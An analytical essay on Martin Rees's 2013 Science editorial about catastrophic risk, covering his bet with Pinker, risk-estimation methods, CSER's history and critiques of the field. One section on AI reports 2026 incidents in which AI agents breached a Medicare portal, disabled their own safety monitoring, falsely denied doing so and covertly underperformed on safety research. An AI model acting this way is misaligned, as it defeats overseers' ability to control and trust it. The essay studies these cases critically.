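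In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley wrote in the Spectator that Rees and Pinker would settle their bet at the end of that month. He expected Rees to pay, although he thought that Rees had won and that Covid was "exactly what he predicted". In a letter in reply, *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that a scientist should keep revising a belief as evidence comes in, which conflicts with the fixed criterion and deadline that a bet needs. He said that Ridley and the biologist Alina Chan had influenced his view in favour of a leak, but that he had also been influenced by Peter Miller's arguments for an animal origin. A payment by Rees would send $400 to charity but would not make the origin of the virus any more certain.

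The bet would be a weak test of Rees's warning even if everyone agreed on the facts. If a biological disaster of this size had a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one from 2003 to the end of 2020 would still have been about 40%. If Covid did leak from a laboratory, Rees was right that an accident could do worldwide harm, but we could learn nothing about terrorists from one leak, and little about how often such accidents happen.

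### Fifty-fifty

Rees gives no probabilities in the *Science* editorial. Ten years earlier, in *Our Final Century*, he had put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilization on Earth would survive to the end of the century. He was writing about a grave setback to present civilization, which a nuclear war could cause while leaving billions of people alive. People often misreport his estimate as a 50% chance of human extinction.

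The figure also covers every cause that Rees considered, including nuclear war, biotechnology and damage to the environment, so it is not an estimate of the risk from AI. It was his own well-informed judgement, not the result of a calculation. He left it out of *Science*, so he did not have to defend it to readers who might have asked where it came from.

### Estimating what has never happened

Other researchers have tried to measure these risks better. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* introduces Seth Baum's reply to a review by Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox. Baum starts from the difficulty that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can work out their probability by counting past cases. The review surveyed ten methods that researchers use instead.

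To estimate the risk of wars or epidemics larger than any seen so far, a researcher can plot how often smaller ones of different sizes occur and extend the curve. Pinker accepts that such events have a "thick tail", meaning that enormous ones are unlikely but not astronomically so. But a slight change in the curve's slope greatly changes the estimated probability of the largest events, and a curve based on natural epidemics may not be a reliable guide to engineered ones.

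Researchers can also break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine them. The Cuban missile crisis calculation multiplies the probability of nuclear war by the probability that such a war would cause extinction. If 1 nuclear war in 100,000 ended in extinction, instead of 1 in 1,000, the result would be a hundred times smaller. More detailed versions, known as fault trees, set out many routes to disaster, but researchers can still miss a route or treat two failures as independent when a single cause could produce both.

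For some dangers, scientists can adapt large computer models. A climate model can estimate how much the smoke from burning cities would cool the planet after a nuclear war, but it can't predict whether governments would share food or fight over it, and the death toll depends heavily on what they do. Such models also need expertise and computing time that a small research group may not have.

When other methods fail, researchers ask people for their estimates. The simplest case is one person's judgment, such as Rees's fifty-fifty. A survey averages many opinions, and more careful exercises let experts discuss their reasons or give more weight to those who do well on test questions. Averaging removes individual quirks but leaves any mistake that the whole group shares, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of future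 events, reward accuracy, but nobody who correctly predicted extinction could collect the winnings. Rees and Pinker bet on a disaster that most people would survive and defined it with some care, but they still ran into a dispute about what had happened.

Baum found that the easiest methods to use generally give the worst results. He also argued that people need a probability for only some of their decisions. Rees's request for a research programme doesn't depend on one, but a government choosing between closing laboratories and building flood defences would need one. Several of these methods also require explicit assumptions, so critics can see which one to dispute, which they can't do with Rees's editorial.

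### AI and the science-fiction test

Rees hoped that research would separate science fiction from real danger. Of the risks he listed, a computer network with a mind of its own looked most like science fiction. In 2014, CSER's founders gave a Guardian reporter material that put runaway AI more than 20 years away.

By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission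 to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI also found that one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, did worse work on some safety research without saying so. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they presented matched tasks as work on making AI more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

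From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that its most advanced models are now trained without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI suspended its most valuable work for eleven days, so it evidently considers loss of control a real possibility. The pause also shows that people could still stop the system after an early warning.

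These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can exceed their instructions, get around safeguards and give false accounts of what they did. They fall well short of the scenario in Rees's editorial, because none of these agents threatened everyone and nobody has shown that they shared a plan or wanted power. Calculating a failure rate from the count of 19 would require knowing how many times agents ran and behaved well, and whether OpenAI noticed and published every failure.

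Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A takeover within those three years would come at least four years before the founders' 20 years were up. Christiano's warning deserves to be taken seriously because he knows the technology well, but it has the same weakness as Rees's fifty-fifty, because there is no record of past takeovers to check it against.

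The time-base argument also applies here, because companies have used agents this capable for only a year or two. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore very little comfort, and very little help in deciding whether Christiano's three years are too short or the founders' 20 were too long.

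## How the editorial was received and what followed

The clearest evidence of the editorial's reception comes from reading lists. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, included it in his online readings on the subject, with a line from its ending about which dangers can stay in the "sci-fi bin" for now. In 2015 Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, reproduced the whole text in the readings for a course at Harvard. The editorial is easy to assign to students because it is a single page in plain English and carries the authority of *Science*. Its place on a syllabus shows that a teacher found it useful, but not that it changed anyone's research.

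*Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023), Natalie Jones's chapter in a book that Rees co-edited, discusses the approach described by Rees's phrase in the title. The editorial was relevant to her subject, but she does not cite it. She takes the phrase from *Our Final Century* and his later book *On the Future* (2018). She also points out that Bostrom had drawn the same distinction between accidents and deliberate destruction in 2002, the year before *Our Final Century* came out.

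### The same case for other audiences

Rees kept making the argument after March 2013. That October he spoke about the risks of an interconnected world in *We must guard against global catastrophes*, a video for the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, of which he was a member. In 2014 he wrote the paper *Existential Risks* for a conference of the Pontifical Academies, which advise the Vatican on the natural and social sciences. It repeated the editorial's list of minor worries and its comparison with the 2008 financial crisis. The editorial had made the charge of denial only in its title, but in the paper Rees wrote, "We (and our political masters) are in denial about catastrophic scenarios."

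The Vatican paper is several times as long as the editorial, and the argument is better for it. Rees corrects his loose use of "existential". He grants that cyberattacks, failing networks and engineered germs could set civilization back badly but "wouldn't wipe us all out", so they are not existential in the strict sense. His possible examples of strictly existential risks come from physics. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, Hans Bethe and two colleagues calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Physicists later considered whether a particle accelerator might convert the Earth into "strangelets", a hypothetical kind of matter, or tear space apart.

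The reassurance about accelerators reverses the time-base argument. Cosmic rays have been colliding across the Galaxy for billions of years at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and they have done neither of these things. So although accelerators are new, the kind of collision they produce has an extremely long safety record. Nobody can offer the same reassurance about a virus designed in a laboratory or a machine more intelligent than people, because neither has occurred naturally.

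Rees also notes that some people would accept odds of 10 million to one against a global disaster, because a devastating asteroid impact in the next year is more likely than that. He replies that people may resign themselves to a natural risk they can do little about without accepting an extra, avoidable one of the same size. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths, which most regulators would consider a lot for a single experiment.

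Rees is more pessimistic in the paper than in the editorial about whether anyone could control the dangers that research identified. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments. Rees thinks such restraint is far less likely now that the research community is larger, more international and more commercial. He fears that whatever the rules, "anything that can be done will be done, somewhere". Complete security against biological error and terror would require measures such as universal surveillance, which he calls unpalatable. This is a serious problem for the editorial, where Rees does not discuss how to stop people from creating the threats.

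In November 2014 Rees gave a lecture at Harvard, *Catastrophic Risks*, which the New Statesman then published, according to CSER's *Martin Rees comments in the New Statesman*. In *Watching the doomsday clock together* (2017), he told university readers that disasters would be faster and more global in a connected world, and that scientists should work together against them. With Covid-19 as a new example, he wrote in the Independent's *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity?* (2021) that "we're in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent threats".

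Rees repeated his argument so often that it is very hard to isolate the editorial's effect. Someone who worries about error and terror today could have got the idea from either book, the Harvard lecture or a newspaper. The editorial came out more than three months after Cambridge announced CSER, so it can't have caused the centre's founding. It may have helped the founders raise money by showing that a leading journal took the subject seriously, but that is a guess.

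### A longer answer on AI

In the editorial, Rees briefly raised the possibility of a computer network with a mind of its own. In the Vatican paper, he raised it again alongside unintelligent robots that go rogue and a supercomputer that lets its controller dominate international finance. Neither of these added scenarios requires a machine with goals of its own, and the financial one is about a person with too much power.

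Rees discussed AI as a mid-century concern, after biological and cyber threats, which he thought could arise from existing technology or technology he expected within 20 years. He noted that computers could not tell a dog from a cat as well as a three-year-old could, or tie shoelaces. He also repeated I. J. Good's argument that a sufficiently versatile superintelligent machine could be the last invention people need to make, because it would design its own successors. He hoped that machines would remain "idiot savants" that excel at only a few things, but he did not claim that they would.

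The example of the dog and the cat was out of date within a few years. Rees had warned in the same paper that scientists have "a rotten record as forecasters", and cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in the 1930s. The abstract of the Harvard lecture lists advanced AI, biotechnology, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and nuclear weapons as powerful technologies whose unintended consequences deserve more study. It emphasizes the three newer technologies more than nuclear ones, so by the end of 2014 Rees was explicitly naming AI as a danger, though he did not rank it against biotechnology.

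Rees's general outlook is less bleak than the titles of his articles. In *Cosmic Thinker Worries about Ends of Science and Humanity*, the science writer John Horgan asks him by email whether, deep down, he thinks we are doomed. Rees answers that he does not, but that "we'll surely have a bumpy ride through this century". He adds that there is no need to put the brakes on technology, and that people should deploy the right kinds more urgently. He was talking about climate change and mass extinctions, with clean energy as his example, so the remark is weak evidence about whether he would want to slow AI development.

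### What became of the Cambridge plan

The research programme that Rees had described in *Science* came about slowly. Once CSER had funding, it hired postdoctoral researchers and began a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. Its members also took part in a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that Tallinn had also helped to found. The conference led to an open letter on research to make AI safe and beneficial.

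The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which focuses on AI, opened in Cambridge in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Price served as academic director of both the new centre and CSER. The new centre studied the effects of AI in general, including those already visible, which let CSER spread its work across biology, climate, nuclear weapons and the other risks on Rees's list.

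In 2018 researchers from CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. Jones counts it among the work that followed, "directly or indirectly", from the analysis of error and terror. The report resembles Rees's concern about small groups with powerful tools much more than his scenario of a computer network with a mind of its own. But many people were worried about the misuse of AI by 2018, and the report had more than two dozen authors, so it would be a stretch to trace it to Rees's one-page editorial.

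CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Leverhulme centre, and offers a master's course. The political theorist S. M. Amadae has directed it since March 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and which was for years better known than CSER, closed in April 2024. By that institute's account, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The dispute was at least as much about administration as about ideas, so the closure is weak evidence that universities had lost interest in catastrophic risks. A centre that teaches students may be harder to close than one that only does research, although CSER's course is too recent to explain why the centre has lasted this long.

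### Rees in Parliament

Rees has sat in the House of Lords since 2005, and his work there is the part of his campaign closest to government. In the Independent article of March 2021, he blamed Britain's poor preparation for Covid-19 on politicians and a public who "downplay the long-term and the global". By then he was on a Lords committee on how the government assesses and plans for risk. In its report that December, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the committee criticised the government for being too secretive about its assessments and paying too little attention to unlikely but severe dangers, and called for a chief risk officer.

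A year later, the government published a resilience framework that provided for a head of resilience and an annual statement to Parliament on the country's risks and preparations. These changes are modest, but they address Rees's complaint, since a minister who must report on a danger every year will find it harder to forget. The pandemic is a much more likely cause of the reforms than anything Rees wrote in 2013. By the time the committee reported, Covid had killed well over 100,000 people in Britain and made it obvious that unprecedented disasters can happen.

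### Who chooses the risks?

As the field grew, some of the sharpest criticism came from people who worked in it. Jones accepts that accidents and attacks matter, but she argues that a focus on careless or malicious individuals hides catastrophes that no individual causes, mainly climate change. Most people who burn coal or petrol are taking part in an economy that rewards it, not making a laboratory mistake or trying to hurt anyone, and the damage accumulates. Jones cites figures that the richest 10% of people caused 52% of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015 and the poorest half only 7%, although poorer countries are generally more exposed to the harm.

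She thinks this unfairness is a practical problem as well as a moral one. Rich countries pressed every country to cut emissions without offering poorer countries enough help, the poorer countries refused, and three decades of disagreement followed. She suggests that negotiators dealing with newer dangers should settle questions of fairness at the start, which is sensible advice for any agreement that nearly every country must join. If Rees is right that forbidden experiments will move elsewhere, a treaty on dangerous biology would need the consent of countries that had no part in writing the first draft.

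Her criticism applies more to the books than to the editorial. In *Science*, Rees put environmental damage from a growing and more demanding population near the top of his list, and he devoted a paragraph to networks that could fail without anyone intending harm. But he did not say which countries cause the dangers or which would suffer most, and the phrase people remember is the one about a few individuals.

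Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who was a researcher at CSER, go further in *Democratising Risk*. They object to an approach they call techno-utopian, in which the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of a vast and technologically advanced future. Bostrom had made an influential argument of this kind a month before Rees's editorial appeared. He argued that if the future could contain enormous numbers of good lives, even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it would be worth more than almost anything else. Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't share these values, and that researchers build them into definitions and rankings that look neutral. For example, someone who counts only the loss of the distant future may rank a disaster that kills a billion people below a much less likely one that kills everyone.

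They want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions, use better methods from other fields that study risk, and separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of whether humanity should continue. They also want the public to have a say in the judgements. They are concerned that the field could create new dangers. A government convinced that any citizen could end civilization would have a reason to watch all of them, and Rees has discussed an oppressive police state as a possible "least-bad safeguard" against people who might make weapons at home, although he found the idea deeply unpalatable.

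The complaint about values hardly applies to the editorial, because Rees does not appeal to trillions of future people, and the disasters he describes would be terrible for people alive now. The complaint about democracy is harder for him to answer. He describes the public as worrying about the wrong things, and he proposes that a group of scientists in Cambridge identify the most genuine risks, with no role for the public.

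Price has defended the field's attention to extreme risks from AI, though he was answering *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, not Cremer and Kemp. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he starts by noting that people can err by raising a false alarm or by dismissing a real danger. Hospitals treat many chest pains as possible heart attacks because missing one may kill the patient, while courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price argues that when the whole species could be lost, the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, even if they are experts.

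A rough calculation shows how low this puts the bar. If a precaution has a cost C, and would prevent a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C divided by L. Suppose C is the equivalent of 80 lives and L is 8 billion lives:

80 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

Price answers the objection that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. He says the engineers who warned about the shuttle had no large statistical trials either, and managers still had to decide whether to launch. He thinks national academies and leading journals should remind both sides of such principles. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society in 2026 made the much stronger request that it acknowledge an emergency.

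Price's rule is convincing when the precaution is cheap, as a research programme is, but much less helpful when the precaution could itself be a disaster. A permanent police state might do more harm than many of the attacks it prevented, so C would be enormous too, and a false alarm would no longer be the safer mistake. The rule also doesn't settle how to weigh a loss of freedom against a loss of life, and specialists in viruses or machine learning have no particular authority on that. Cremer and Kemp's demand for public judgement therefore matters more as the proposals move from studying a danger to controlling people.
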